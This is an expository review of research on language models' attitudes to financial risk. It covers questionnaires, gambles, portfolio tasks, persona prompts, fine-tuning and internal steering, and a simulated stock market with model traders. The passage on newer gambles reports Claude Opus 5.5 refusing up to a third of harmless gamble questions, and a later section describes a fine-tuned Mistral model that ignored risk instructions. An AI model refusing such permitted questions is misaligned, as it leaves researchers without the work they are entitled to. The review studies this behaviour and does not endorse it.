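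Researchers have measured models' attitudes to risk with the questionnaires that banks give to new clients, choices between gambles, and tasks in which the model divides money among assets. Gambles have stated odds, so the model's beliefs about the market should matter less. Dividing money is closest to real investing, but the result depends on both the model's attitude to risk and its beliefs about the assets.

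### Questionnaires

In *Investor risk profiles of large language models*, Cho, Bae and Kim (2026) gave three models from 2024 a questionnaire from the American broker Charles Schwab. Five of its seven questions measure risk tolerance, and the other two cover how long the money will stay invested. Each model answered the questionnaire 100 times after being told to suppose it was an individual investor. Cho and colleagues then replaced this description with various personas. The table shows average risk-tolerance scores, where a higher score means more willingness to take risks.

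| Description in the prompt | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual investor | 24.7 | 20.0 | 19.7 |
| Risk-averse | 11.4 | 9.7 | 9.0 |
| Risk-neutral | 21.7 | 17.9 | 21.8 |
| Risk-seeking | 39.0 | 34.0 | 38.5 |
| In their 20s | 29.9 | 24.1 | 23.3 |
| In their 50s | 19.9 | 21.1 | 15.2 |
| Below-average wealth | 13.2 | 8.1 | 7.1 |
| Above-average wealth | 29.6 | 31.0 | 30.8 |

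By default, GPT-4o scores as a moderately aggressive investor on Schwab's scale, while Gemini and Llama score as moderate. Gemini gave the same answers in all 100 runs, and GPT-4o's answers varied the most. The five-point gap between GPT-4o and Llama is small compared with the effect of a persona, which can move a model's score by nearly 30 points.

The questionnaire also asks how much the investor knows about investing and which investments they have owned. A model has never owned any, so it has to invent a person, and its score partly describes that person. This makes some of the persona effects less impressive, because a model told to play someone with no investing experience can't plausibly claim to know a lot about investing, and so will score lower even if its attitude to risk is unchanged.

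A questionnaire can also miss differences between models. Wang, Li and Chen (2025), in *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, gave six small open models a 13-question test that financial planners often use. All six scored between 22.7 and 27.8, which counts as average risk tolerance. Wang and colleagues then had the models choose between pairs of lotteries and looked for the mathematical description of risk preferences that best predicted each model's choices. The best description predicted 94% of one Llama model's choices but only 60% of a small DeepSeek model's, where guessing would get about half right. The DeepSeek model's "average" score is therefore a poor guide to what it will choose.

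### Choices between portfolios with stated risks

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, asked twelve models to choose between two portfolios described only by their expected return and standard deviation. The models had to reply with a single letter, so they could not reason in writing first. Buchanan and Foster assumed that a model values a portfolio at

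value = μ − β(σ² + μ²)

where μ is the expected return and σ the standard deviation, both in percent, and β measures risk aversion. For example, compare a portfolio with a return of 10% and a standard deviation of 30% with one with 6% and 10%. The returns differ by 4, and the terms in brackets are 1,000 and 136, a difference of 864. A model should prefer the riskier portfolio if its β is below 4/864, or 0.0046.

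All twelve models were risk-averse, with β ranging from 0.0031 for Qwen3-8B to 0.0114 for Ministral 3 8B. Qwen should therefore choose the riskier portfolio in this example and Ministral the safer one. Multiplying β by about 200 converts it to the γ in the allocation rule, which is 0.6 for Qwen and 2.3 for Ministral. With an excess return of 5% and a volatility of 20%, Ministral would hold about 55% of its money in shares, while Qwen would borrow as much as it owned and put it all into shares. Most of the models were only mildly risk-averse, since eight of the twelve would put all their money or more into shares.

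None of the models favoured a portfolio with a lower return and more risk, and they rarely showed circular preferences, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. But most strongly tended to choose by position when the two portfolios were identical. Adding a third portfolio that was worse than both also changed how strongly models preferred one of the original two. Buchanan and Foster conclude that a model's ranking of portfolios is fairly stable but the strength of its preferences is not. This matters most in close decisions, where a small change in strength can reverse the choice.

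The same version of GPT-4o took both this test and the Schwab questionnaire, as did Llama 3.1 70B. GPT-4o was five points bolder than Llama on the questionnaire but more cautious when choosing portfolios, with a β of 0.007 against Llama's 0.005. Two old models are too few to settle whether a questionnaire score predicts a model's investment choices, but this result is a direct reason to doubt it.

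### Gambles on newer models

The most recent evidence comes from *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Rethink Priorities. They measured each model's certainty equivalent, the guaranteed amount it considers exactly as good as a gamble. In their basic test, a model could take a 50% chance of 20 tokens (worthless points) or a guaranteed amount between 5 and 15 tokens. The gamble is worth 10 tokens on average, so a model that accepts a guaranteed 8 is risk-averse. Because the amounts were whole numbers, a risk-neutral model that gambles when offered 9 and takes a guaranteed 10 gets a measured certainty equivalent of 9.5.

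They also tested gambles in dollars, with average payoffs from $10 to $10 million. In each gamble, the model could win either half or one and a half times the average. The last two columns of the table show how much of the average payoff a model would give up for a guaranteed payoff.

| Model | Playing for itself (tokens) | Playing for a person (tokens) | Given up at $10 | Given up at $10 million |
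|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.50 | 9.50 | 0% | about 8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 9.50 | 9.10 | about 5% | about 15% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 9.50 | 9.48 | about 10% | about 24% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.10 | 7.98 | about 5% | about 15% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.44 | 9.58 | under 4% | under 4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 9.50 | 9.50 | under 4% | under 4% |

GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash were extremely stable when the researchers reworded the question or put the options in a different order. Claude Opus 5 was not. Its certainty equivalent moved by almost one token when the order changed and by about one and a half when it saw the guaranteed amounts together instead of one at a time. (The paper's text calls Opus 5 the more stable model, but the published figures measure variation, so they mean the opposite.)

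A model whose attitude to risk stayed the same under rewording could still change its attitude in a different situation. All four of the newer commercial models became more cautious as the stakes rose. Five of the nine models that played for different recipients also changed with the recipient, and all five were most cautious when playing for a person. Kimi K3 had the largest gap, with a certainty equivalent of 9.60 when playing for itself and 7.76 when playing for a person. The effect of the recipient matters for investing because a model normally invests someone else's money.

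Growing caution at higher stakes may reflect one constant attitude. A person with $1 million and a γ of 2 would care little about the risk in a $10 gamble but a great deal about the risk in a $10 million gamble. A model that assumed a fixed amount of wealth would behave the same way. This cannot be the whole explanation, since Claude Sonnet 5 gave up 10% of the average payoff even when only $10 was at stake. It had been risk-neutral on a wider gamble in tokens, so putting the question in dollars may itself have made it more cautious.

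Mikaelson and colleagues also gave the models realistic situations. In one, the model managed a pension fund for teachers and had to choose between a fund with a guaranteed return of, for example, 5.5% a year for ten years and one with an equal chance of earning 12% or 2%. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash were strongly risk-averse here, though they were close to risk-neutral in nearly every other situation, from farming to medicine. For both models, this was the only one of 21 situations in which their choices differed noticeably from those they made in bare gambles with similar numbers. Those gambles would therefore have been a poor guide to their investment decisions.

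"Strongly risk-averse" can still describe a fairly ordinary investor. In one printed answer, Claude Opus 5 preferred a certain 6% return to an even chance of 12% or 2%, which averages 7%. Over ten years, a dollar grows to $1.79 at 6%, $3.11 at 12% and $1.22 at 2%. An investor with a constant γ of 2 values a final sum of W dollars at −1/W. That makes the certain return worth −0.56 and the gamble −0.57, so this investor would choose as Opus did. Under the allocation rule, the same investor would hold 62.5% in shares. Opus also gave a good reason for its choice: the fund owed teachers fixed pensions, and a shortfall would hurt them more than a surplus would help.

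These results do not cover every newer model. Claude Opus 5.5 refused so many questions, up to a third of the time in some of the bare gambles, that Mikaelson and colleagues left it out of their main analysis. The tests also did not include the leading models released in November 2026.

### Dividing money among assets

*Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2026) tries to separate a model's attitude to risk from its view of the market. Six models received the last 60 price changes of three simulated assets, with low, medium and high volatility. They first classified each asset as rising, flat or falling, then rated the risk in the market from 0 to 100, and finally divided the money among the assets. Sun and colleagues could then compare how much risk two models took when they gave the market the same risk rating. This distinguishes a model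 that holds few volatile assets because it rates the market as risky from one that does so because it is risk-averse.

The models also steered a drone through wind and decided how urgently simulated patients needed treatment. Five of the six ranked in the same order in all three tasks, from most cautious to boldest: Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3 Max and GPT-5.2. Grok 4 was the most cautious of the six with money and patients but the boldest with the drone.

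This agreement is unlikely to be luck, since five models would fall into the same order in all three tasks by chance only about once in 14,400 attempts. Sun and colleagues excluded Grok after seeing the results, but even if they could have excluded any one of the six models, the probability would be at most about one in 2,400. The order does not show how far apart the models were, and some were less consistent than others from one run to the next. In the investment task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 always made the same kind of allocation when it reported a similar level of risk, while Gemini 3 Pro made its most common kind only 70% of the time.

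A more serious problem with the investment task is that the allocation rule depends on expected return as well as risk, and Sun and colleagues compared models that reported the same risk but may have forecast different returns. The simulation gave all three assets practically the same expected return, and the models could not hold cash. Any risk-averse investor who knew this would choose the portfolio with the smallest swings, whatever their γ. A model that put more money into the volatile asset than another did may just have forecast a higher return for it. The models' stated trends for each asset could have helped to check this, but the analysis did not use them. The best evidence that the differences come from attitude to risk is the matching order in the other two tasks, where there were no returns to forecast.

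No one appears to have given the same current models a questionnaire, a set of gambles and a portfolio to manage, so we don't know whether what a model says or how it gambles predicts its allocations. A developer's name is a poor guide to a particular model's attitude to risk. Claude models were relatively cautious in the allocation task, the gambles and the masked trading test, but Claude Haiku 4.5 was less risk-averse than GPT-4o in the choices between portfolios. GPT-5.2 invested more boldly than Gemini 3 Pro, but GPT-5.6 Luna took less market risk than Gemini 3.5 Flash when trading. Mikaelson and colleagues themselves warn that models' stated preferences have correlated only weakly with what they do as agents.

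### Whose attitude is the default?

A model given no information about the client still has to choose a level of risk. *AI and Perception Biases in Investments* (Fedyk, Kakhbod and colleagues, 2025) compared this default with the views of 1,272 Americans. The participants rated shares, bonds and cash from 1 (very negative) to 5 (very positive), and GPT-4, now an old model, answered the same questions 1,350 times. In 150 of these runs, the prompt gave no age, sex or income.

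| | Shares | Bonds | Cash |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, average | 3.8 | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| Young men with high incomes | 4.2 | 3.7 | 2.9 |
| GPT-4, no details given | 4.6 | 4.0 | 2.9 |

Fedyk and colleagues divided the human respondents into eight groups by age, sex and income, and matched each of GPT-4's answers to the group it most resembled. Young people with high incomes were the best match for 83% of the answers, although they made up only about a quarter of the sample. But GPT-4's answers favoured shares even more strongly than this group's did. Any respondent with a strong preference for shares would have best matched the group that favoured them most, so the match alone does not show that GPT-4 was imitating young high earners.

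To test this, Fedyk and colleagues added up to 20 invented survey answers to the prompt, attributed to people of various ages and incomes. They reversed the ratings, so that young high earners disliked shares. GPT-4 then rated shares much lower, and with 20 examples more than half of its answers resembled those of older people with low incomes. The researchers take this as a sign that the model adopts the identity of a young high earner and copies whatever such people seem to prefer.

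I think the test is weaker than it looks. Most people rate shares above the midpoint of the scale, so reversing the ratings would put most of the examples below it, whatever the person's age or income. A model that ignored the personal details and copied the average rating would also give shares a low rating. When asked to describe the person it was imagining, GPT-4 mostly described someone young with a high income, which is better evidence that it had assumed an identity.

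Other studies comparing models with people differ on how cautious models are. *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found two models more risk-averse in lotteries than participants from Sydney, Dhaka, Hong Kong and Nanjing. *Artificial Finance* (Erdem and Ashok, 2025) put questions that people in 53 countries had answered to seven models, and found the models mostly risk-neutral. The models' answers were closer to each other than to those of any country except Tanzania. Erdem and Ashok suggest that East African workers who rated answers during training may have influenced the models, but with 53 countries to compare, one could easily resemble the models by chance.

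There is also some evidence that models differ less from each other than people do. In Sun and colleagues' tasks, the six models fell within a narrow part of the range covered by 100 human participants. A sample of six usually covers a narrower range than a sample of 100, so the comparison exaggerates the difference. But if the pattern holds for more models, a client with an unusual attitude to risk could not find a suitable adviser just by switching models.

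### How much of the default survives a prompt

A model's default attitude to risk may matter little if a sentence about the client is enough to replace it. When Fedyk and colleagues told GPT-4 the age, sex and income of the person to simulate, its average ratings of shares, bonds and cash for each group correlated at 0.73 with those of real people. This is partly because nearly everyone prefers shares to cash, but the correlations were also high for shares alone (0.78) and cash alone (0.77). The correlation was lower for bonds (0.58), which GPT-4 wrongly rated higher for women than for men.

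Models also adapt the actual portfolios they recommend to the client. *Using Large Language Models for Financial Advice* tested its 32 models with 64 investor profiles that varied in risk preference, home country, sex, experience and interest in sustainable investing. The models generally adjusted the riskiness of the portfolio to the investor, and larger models did so more. *Using GPT-4 for Financial Advice*, an earlier study by some of the same researchers (Fieberg, Hornuf and Streich), found that GPT-4 took account of risk tolerance but hardly reacted to how long the client wanted to invest.

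The persona in the prompt affected scores on the Schwab questionnaire much more than the choice of model did. Averaged over the three models, the score was 10 for the risk-averse persona, 20 for the risk-neutral one and 37 for the risk-seeking one, a range of 27 points. Averaged over the three personas, it was 24 for GPT-4o, 23 for Llama and 21 for Gemini, a range of less than four. The order of the models also changed, since Llama had been the most cautious by default. Most of the default difference between these models disappeared when the prompt explicitly stated an attitude to risk.

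The differences between models persisted better under other descriptions. Llama had the lowest score at every age that Cho and colleagues tested, from the 20s to the 50s. This makes sense, because a client's age affects how much risk they should take, but the model still has to decide the amount. Even a direct instruction leaves the model some choice. "Risk-averse" could mean a γ of 3 or 10, which would put 42% or 12.5% in shares under the assumptions used earlier. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, the gap between the highest and lowest scores grew from 5 points to 13 when the prompt encouraged risk-taking. Much of this increase came from models without the usual training to follow instructions, which reacted less strongly to the prompt.

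*A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM* (2025) told a model to be 10%, 20% or 30% more risk-averse than usual, then asked it to choose between a fund that tracks the S&P 500 and American government bonds. The instruction could affect how the model represented other economic concepts as well as its attitude to risk. If a cautious persona lowers a model's return forecasts as well as raising its risk aversion, the allocation rule counts the client's caution twice. Raising γ from 2 to 4 would cut the holding in the earlier example from 62.5% to about 31%. If the expected excess return also fell from 5% to 3%, the holding would drop to about 19%.

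Details that the client did not mean as instructions can also affect the advice. Choukhmane and colleagues took requests for advice that did not mention the writer's sex and added a sentence such as "I am a man". GPT-5.2 recommended different amounts of shares to men and women for the same question. This effect accounted for a third of the total difference between the sexes, and the rest came from differences in what men and women wrote. *Using Large Language Models for Financial Advice* found no discrimination by sex, but it used profiles written by researchers and mostly older models.

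The result also shows that a model can imitate a group well and still give bad advice to one of its members. Women rate shares lower than men on average, and GPT-4 reproduced this difference when Fedyk and colleagues told it to imagine a woman. This is useful in a simulated survey, but a woman who asks for advice without mentioning her attitude to risk has given the adviser no reason to assume that it matches the average for women.

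The evidence so far suggests that models have a default attitude to risk that prompts can largely override, at least when they state the desired attitude directly. But most of this evidence comes from questionnaires and older models, and a persona that changes one answer may not hold through months of trading. No one appears to have published a test of how personas change the allocations of the leading models of late 2026. Giving a number should work better than using a word like "cautious", but it may not remove the default completely, since the models that Carlin and colleagues limited to a range of beta still favoured the top of that range.

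## How training and model size change preferences and forecasts

Comparing finished models can show that their attitudes to risk differ, but not why. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, for example, come from different developers and probably differ in training text, size and post-training. Any of these could make one more cautious than the other. To find the cause of a tendency, researchers have to change the model and keep the questions the same. The most direct way is to train one model further and compare its answers before and after.

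### Training a model to be harmless, helpful and honest

In *How Ethical Should AI Be?*, Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2024) fine-tuned a small Mistral model from 2023, which is now very old. Fine-tuning means training a model further on a small set of examples. They used about 180 questions, each with an approved answer and a bad one. In one, a user asks how to make a bomb, and the approved answer is a refusal. The questions were divided equally among harmlessness, helpfulness and honesty. The researchers trained one version of the model on each group and another on all three together. They then offered each version $10 and asked how much it would bet on an even chance of doubling its stake or losing it.

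Over 100 trials, the original model bet $6.98 on average. The versions trained only on harmlessness or only on helpfulness bet about $5, and the version trained on all three values bet $1.82. Training on all three values made the model much more cautious, but it still bet more than a risk-averse investor should. Each dollar staked returns a dollar on average, so such an investor should bet nothing.

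*AI as Decision-Maker* (Ouyang, Yun and Zheng, 2025), the newer version of the paper, used a more favorable gamble, which gains 15.5 cents per dollar on average, and added other tests. The table compares Mistral before and after training on all three values.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Stated willingness to take risks (0 to 10) | 6.28 | 4.05 |
| Dollars bet, out of 10 | 5.65 | 1.05 |
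| Choice among six gambles (1 is safest) | 4.05 | 2.00 |
| Money in shares instead of bonds (0 to 10) | 5.84 | 3.49 |

The last test is the closest to investing. In the printed prompt, shares return 9.08% a year with a volatility of 17.93%, and bonds return 4.25%. Under the allocation rule, holding 58% in shares corresponds to a γ of about 2.6, and holding 35% corresponds to about 4.3. The change is substantial, but neither value of γ would be unusual for a human investor.

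Extra caution can also be the right response. In the 2024 paper, Ouyang and colleagues gave the models average returns from recessions since 2000, in which American shares lost money. The original model put 43% in shares and the trained one put in 4%. With returns from other periods, the original model put in 54% and the trained one 35%. The trained model therefore responded more strongly to the returns, and its low holding in the recession test was the better decision.

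But the trained model responded less to instructions. When Ouyang and colleagues told the original model to be risk-loving, risk-neutral or risk-averse, it bet $8.16, $7.16 and $1.78 respectively. The trained model bet nothing each time. When dividing money between shares and bonds, it put slightly more in shares if told to be risk-averse (36%) than if told to be risk-neutral (34%). Ouyang and colleagues conclude that the training creates a lasting aversion to risk that prompts cannot easily override. I think these results look more like a model that has partly stopped following instructions. GPT-4o has had far more post-training, yet it still followed risk personas on the Schwab questionnaire.

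Other results also suggest that the training did more than change Mistral's values. Before training, the model picked the approved answer about half of the time, no better than guessing between two answers, so some of its later improvement may come from learning how to do the test. Its score on a sentiment recognition test also fell from 70% to 17%.

The experiment needed a control group, a version of the model trained on a similar amount of text unrelated to ethics. Zheng, one of the three researchers, found in *Memory and Generative AI* that even training a model on restaurant reviews significantly affected its investment choices. In *When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong*, Zheng reports that positive and negative training texts affected risk-taking differently, even when the texts were unrelated to finance. Mistral's caution could therefore come partly from the tone of the approved answers,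 many of which are refusals or warnings.

Ouyang and colleagues also trained GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo, a Llama model and a Qwen model. They estimate that a 10% rise in a model's ethics score lowers its appetite for risk by 2 to 8%. They asked each model the questions 500 times, but the estimate comes from only five models. Mistral had the largest gain in ethics and one of the largest falls in risk-taking, while GPT-4o, which began with ethics scores above 90%, hardly changed on either. In the wider group of models they tested, those with better safety ratings tended to be more cautious, but the ratings explained only about 9% of the variation in stated caution.

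### Did the training make forecasts too cautious?

Ouyang and colleagues then had the Mistral models read earnings calls from 2015 to 2019 and predict whether each company would raise or cut its investment in assets such as factories and equipment. A substantial increase scored 1, a substantial decrease −1, and both "no change" and "no information is provided" scored 0. The original model's average score was 0.124. Training on harmlessness alone lowered it to 0.050, and training on all three values to 0.001.

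They describe the last result as excessive caution and warn that such models could lead companies to invest too little. But a pessimistic model would predict cuts and score below zero. An average of almost exactly zero could just as well come from a model that nearly always answers that the text contains no information. Such answers are useless for planning investment, but the problem is a failure to forecast rather than caution.

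The paper also reports that moderate training improved the forecasts. In a regression predicting companies' actual investment two quarters later, the coefficient on the model's score rose from 0.06 for the original model to 0.53 for the version trained on honesty. This comparison is misleading if the trained model's scores vary less, because dividing every score by ten would make the coefficient ten times as large without improving the forecasts. The whole regression explained 87.3% of the variation in every case, so any improvement was very small.

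### Older, newer, smaller and larger models

In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) compared twelve existing models, three each from OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama families. Each family supplied a large model from 2023 or 2024, a smaller model of about the same age, and a predecessor. All twelve are now old. Each model answered 16 questions from psychology, six about preferences and ten about beliefs, 100 times each.

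One of the preference questions has two parts. In the first, you receive $1,000 and choose between another $500 for certain and an even chance of another $1,000 or nothing. In the second, you receive $2,000 and choose between losing $500 for certain and an even chance of losing $1,000 or nothing. Both parts offer the same final outcomes, a certain $1,500 or an even chance of $1,000 or $2,000, so someone who cares only about how much money they end up with should make the same choice twice. Most people take the certain amount in the first part and gamble in the second, because they treat gains and losses differently. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro did the same in all 100 trials. Llama 3 70B always chose the certain option in both parts.

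The belief questions test reasoning about evidence and probability. One concerns the gambler's fallacy, the idea that a coin is more likely to land tails after a run of heads. All four large models always answered this question correctly.

Bini and colleagues classified each answer as rational, human-like (the mistake that most people make) or neither. The table shows, in percentage points, how the frequency of each kind of answer differed between models.

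| Kind of answer | Newer compared with older | Larger compared with smaller |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences, rational | −23 | −33 |
| Preferences, human-like | +27 | +22 |
| Beliefs, rational | +41 | +24 |
| Beliefs, human-like | −33 | −16 |

The more capable models made fewer mistakes about probability, but their preferences became more like people's. The increase of 22 points was not statistically significant. The other preference results are also less certain than their published significance suggests, because they rest on six questions. Changing one answer would move a model's result by 17 points.

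Bini and colleagues suggest that preference training on human ratings explains the trend in preferences. Raters who dislike losses may prefer answers that avoid losses, and newer models may have had more of this training. For beliefs, they suggest that more training text and computing power help a model learn how probability works.

They did not test either idea, and all twelve models had some training on human feedback. A simpler explanation may be that the questions are famous. Textbooks explain why the gambler's fallacy is wrong, so a model that has learned more from textbooks should avoid it. When the same books discuss gains and losses, they report what most people choose, and a model may learn to repeat that choice. Both trends could then come from learning more from psychology texts, even without human feedback.

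New material is a better test, because the model cannot have read about it. Bini and colleagues showed six of the models price charts for 1,000 American shares and asked how much of a sum of money they would invest in each. In an earlier experiment, people had put more into shares whose charts had eye-catching gains. The smaller models tended to put less into such shares, and the larger models showed this tendency less. Bini and colleagues describe the larger models as more human-like, but these models mostly neither avoided such shares nor clearly preferred them. On one of the two measures, the total effect was still slightly negative for GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and close to zero for Claude 3 Opus.

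In the same experiment, model size had no consistent effect on willingness to invest. For a share with average characteristics, the fitted results imply that Claude 3 Opus invested 16 percentage points less of its money than the smaller Claude 3 Haiku, and GPT-4 invested 9 points less than GPT-4o. Gemini 1.5 Pro invested 7 points more than Gemini 1.5 Flash.

Even a consistent difference would not have shown that size was the cause. Llama 2 70B and Llama 3 70B are equally large, but Meta trained the newer one on roughly eight times as much text and also changed its post-training. The study treats GPT-4o as the smaller version of GPT-4, but OpenAI has not published the size of either, and GPT-4o is newer and scores higher on a standard knowledge test. Comparing Llama 3 8B with 70B is a better test of the effect of size because the two have similar designs and training text. To separate the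 effects of pretraining and post-training, researchers could ask the 16 questions of one open model at each saved stage of its training, as Parikh did with brands.

### Forecasts from past returns

Bini and colleagues also tested beliefs with series of random numbers, which no textbook could have discussed. Each number followed the rule

next value = ρ × current value + random shock

where ρ is the persistence of the series. If ρ is 0, the current value contains no information about the next one, and the best forecast is the long-run average, here zero. If ρ is 1, the best forecast is the current value. The models saw a chart of 40 values and forecast the next two. Bini and colleagues then worked out what value of ρ the forecasts implied.

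The larger models' forecasts for the next value implied a ρ close to the true one. The smaller models' forecasts implied a ρ that was too high, especially when the true ρ was low, which is the same error people make. Suppose the true ρ is 0.2 and the current value is 50. The best forecast is 10, but someone who believes ρ is 0.6 will forecast 30. The larger models also made this error when they forecast five steps ahead, and when they forecast the next value after the prompt described the type of process in more detail. The added detail did not affect people in the original experiment.

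This matters for shares because their returns have very little persistence. In *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?* (Chen, Green and colleagues, 2025), models forecast short-term returns from past returns and price charts. The models predicted that trends would continue, although the returns of individual shares tend to reverse over short periods. In simulations, as in the work of Bini and colleagues, this error was larger for less persistent series and hard to remove. It also fits the preference for rising shares in the masked Chinese trading test. A model may buy recent winners because it misjudges persistence, even if it has no preference for momentum as a style.

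Chen and colleagues found that the forecasts were too optimistic on average but understated how large the biggest gains could be. To see how both errors can occur together, suppose, with invented numbers, that a share has an average monthly return of 1% and a one in ten chance of gaining more than 12%. A model might forecast an average return of 2% and a one in ten chance of gaining more than 7%. Its range of likely outcomes is then too narrow, so actual returns will fall outside it more often than the model forecasts. A trader who relied on such ranges would underestimate the risk of holding the share and how often a price jump would cause losses on a short position.

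### Prompts that correct mistakes, and prompts that make them worse

A user who cannot retrain a model can try to correct it in the prompt. Bini and colleagues first tried one sentence telling the model to think of itself as a rational investor who uses expected utility, the standard theory of rational choice under risk. This prompt raised the proportion of rational answers by 4.3 percentage points on preferences and 3.3 points on beliefs, though the gain on beliefs was only weakly significant. Telling the model to think of itself as a real-world retail investor lowered the proportion by 3.9 points on preferences and had no clear effect on beliefs.

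Two longer prompts did worse than the single sentence on three questions about gains, losses and small probabilities. One added instructions to calculate expected utility by listing every possible level of wealth, working out the utility of each, multiplying it by its probability and adding up the results. Rational answers fell by about 10 points, but the change was not statistically significant. The other prompt added a summary of the mistakes people make and told the model to avoid them. Rational answers fell by 29 points and human-like ones rose by about 20.

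Bini and colleagues blame information overload. The answer format may matter as much. In the printed prompt, the model must fill in a template that starts with its choice, followed by its confidence and an explanation of fewer than 50 words. A language model writes from beginning to end, so it had to choose before it could write out any of the four steps. Models that reason before answering can do the calculation first, so the procedure might help them. The other prompt's failure is easier to understand, because the summary describes the human choices in detail, and a model can pick these up more easily than the instruction to do the opposite.

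### Training a model towards human attitudes to risk

Developers can also change a tendency through training aimed at it. In *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs*, Liu, Yang and Tam (2025) studied two small open models, Llama 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B. They first asked the models to judge the risk attitudes of 400 invented people. Llama labelled 44% of the men risk-loving, but 4% of the women. When the models chose between gambles while playing these people, however, their choices hardly differed by the person's age or sex, so their judgments about who takes risks did not carry over to the gambles.

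To connect the two, Liu and colleagues paired each persona with a statement that fitted its attitude and one that did not. For a risk-loving persona, the fitting statement might be that risky bets feel thrilling. They then trained the models with direct preference optimization, which minimises

loss = −log S(b[log(P(f)/P₀(f)) − log(P(u)/P₀(u))])

Here f is the fitting statement and u is the unfitting one. P is the probability the model being trained gives to a statement, and P₀ is the probability the original model gave to it. S maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and b controls how far the model may move from the original. The loss falls when f becomes more probable and u less probable than in the original model.

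Liu and colleagues tested the result on new personas. They described the models' choices with a standard formula that values a gain of x dollars at x^α and a loss of x dollars at −λx^β. If α and β are equal, a λ above 1 means that a loss counts for more than an equal gain. Studies of people often find λ values around 2. These are the average values of λ for Llama.

| Persona | Before training | After training |
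|---|---|---|
| Bold about gains and losses | 0.42 | 0.16 |
| Bold about gains, cautious about losses | 0.53 | 0.74 |
| Cautious about gains, bold about losses | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| Cautious about both | 0.32 | 0.55 |

Before training, Llama gave losses less weight when playing a cautious person than when playing a bold one. Training reversed this by raising λ, the weight on losses, for people who fear losses and lowering it for those who do not. A general disturbance of the model would be unlikely to move λ in the right direction for both groups, so this result is better evidence of a specific effect than the Mistral experiment. Scores on a broad test of knowledge also stayed the same.

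The trained model still imitated cautious people poorly. With the average values for the most cautious personas, including α and β, a $100 loss counts only about 37% as much as a $100 gain, up from 28% before training. Attitudes to gains barely changed. The model also supplied the labels for its own training, so it learned to act on its existing stereotypes.

### Adjusting a model's internal activity

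Researchers can also adjust a model's internal values without changing its weights, as Park and colleagues did to shift the balance between buying and selling. *A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM* does this with Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model from 2024. A sparse autoencoder, a separate network attached to the model, translates its internal values into a much longer list of features, few of which are active at once. Each feature should correspond to one recognisable concept. The researchers linked 7,278 of about 131,000 features to economic topics such as debt, monetary policy and risk aversion, and could then turn a single feature up or down.

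The researchers compared adjusting the model's risk-aversion feature with prompting, using a test that has a correct answer. The model chose between two projects with the same risk but different values, so any investor should pick the more valuable one, however cautious they are. When the researchers turned up the feature, the model always chose correctly. When they told it more and more strongly to be risk-averse, it eventually switched to the worse project, and features linked to evaluating investments became less active. Prompts asking for 1%, 2% or 3% more risk aversion also changed its choices abruptly, while adjusting the feature changed them gradually.

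The paper applies the same method to optimism, which earlier research had linked to post-training. Turning down a feature for positive sentiment made the model classify fewer news items as good, and returns were higher after the items it still classified as good. The Sharpe ratio of a simulated portfolio that bought on good news and sold short on bad news rose from 4.24 to 4.51. Funds very rarely achieve ratios this high, so only the difference between the two figures is informative, and it is small. Prompting the model to be less optimistic lowered the ratio well below 4.24.

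These experiments show that the features can change a model's choices, but not that they produce its usual tendencies, which may have another cause. To show that post-training caused the optimism, researchers would need to compare the same features in a model before and after post-training. The method also requires access to a model's internal values, which the developers of most leading commercial models do not provide, so people who invest with those models can only change the prompt.

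## StockAgent: two models in the same simulated market

People who can change only the prompt need to know how much of a model's trading will stay the same regardless of the prompt. *When AI Meets Finance* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) investigates this with StockAgent, an artificial stock market in which every trader is a language model. The paper compares agents based on OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo with agents based on Google's Gemini-Pro 1.0 and concludes that each model's intrinsic tendencies persist despite external factors. Both models are now very old, and no one appears to have repeated the comparison with the models of late 2026.

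The simulation had 200 agents and two shares without real company names. Share A was in a chemical company listed for ten years, and share B was in a technology company listed for three. Each agent received a random amount of wealth and one of four personas: conservative, aggressive, balanced or growth-oriented. On each simulated day, the agents decided whether to take out a loan, traded in three sessions, made predictions for the next day and posted on a message board that the others could read. Interest rates changed and the companies issued reports on scheduled dates.

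The agents' own trades set the prices. Neither share had a history outside the simulation, so look-ahead bias was not a problem. But the agents still knew what each company did, so a model that prefers technology companies in general could act on that preference without seeing a real company's name, such as Nvidia.

### Fifty times as many shares in each trade

In share A, the GPT agents traded 3,118,792 shares in 384 trades, while the Gemini agents traded 128,981 shares in 800 trades. The average trade was about 8,100 shares for GPT and 160 for Gemini. At a price of 30 per share, those trades would be worth about 244,000 and 4,800 in the simulation's money.

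The two models probably traded differently in this market, since chance is unlikely to explain a fifty-fold gap. Even if luck typically made a run's average trade three times larger or smaller than usual, the gap would still be about 2.5 times the typical difference between two runs of the same model, measured on a logarithmic scale.

However, the prompt urged the agents to buy and sell as much as they could. One model might take this as a reason to place large orders, and another as a reason to trade often. That could explain why the GPT agents made about half as many trades as the Gemini agents but much larger ones. If so, the gap comes from how each model interprets an instruction, and might disappear if the prompt asked the agents to trade only when they saw a good reason. A few enormous trades by agents who happened to start out rich could also have raised the average trade size, so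 the median would be a useful check.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues also describe optimistic and pessimistic leanings among the agents. Their text doesn't match their tables on the two shares, so it is hard to tell which model was optimistic about which share. Trading volume doesn't show which, because every trade has a buyer and a seller. In a market full of optimists, the price would rise, but there might be few trades because hardly anyone would want to sell.

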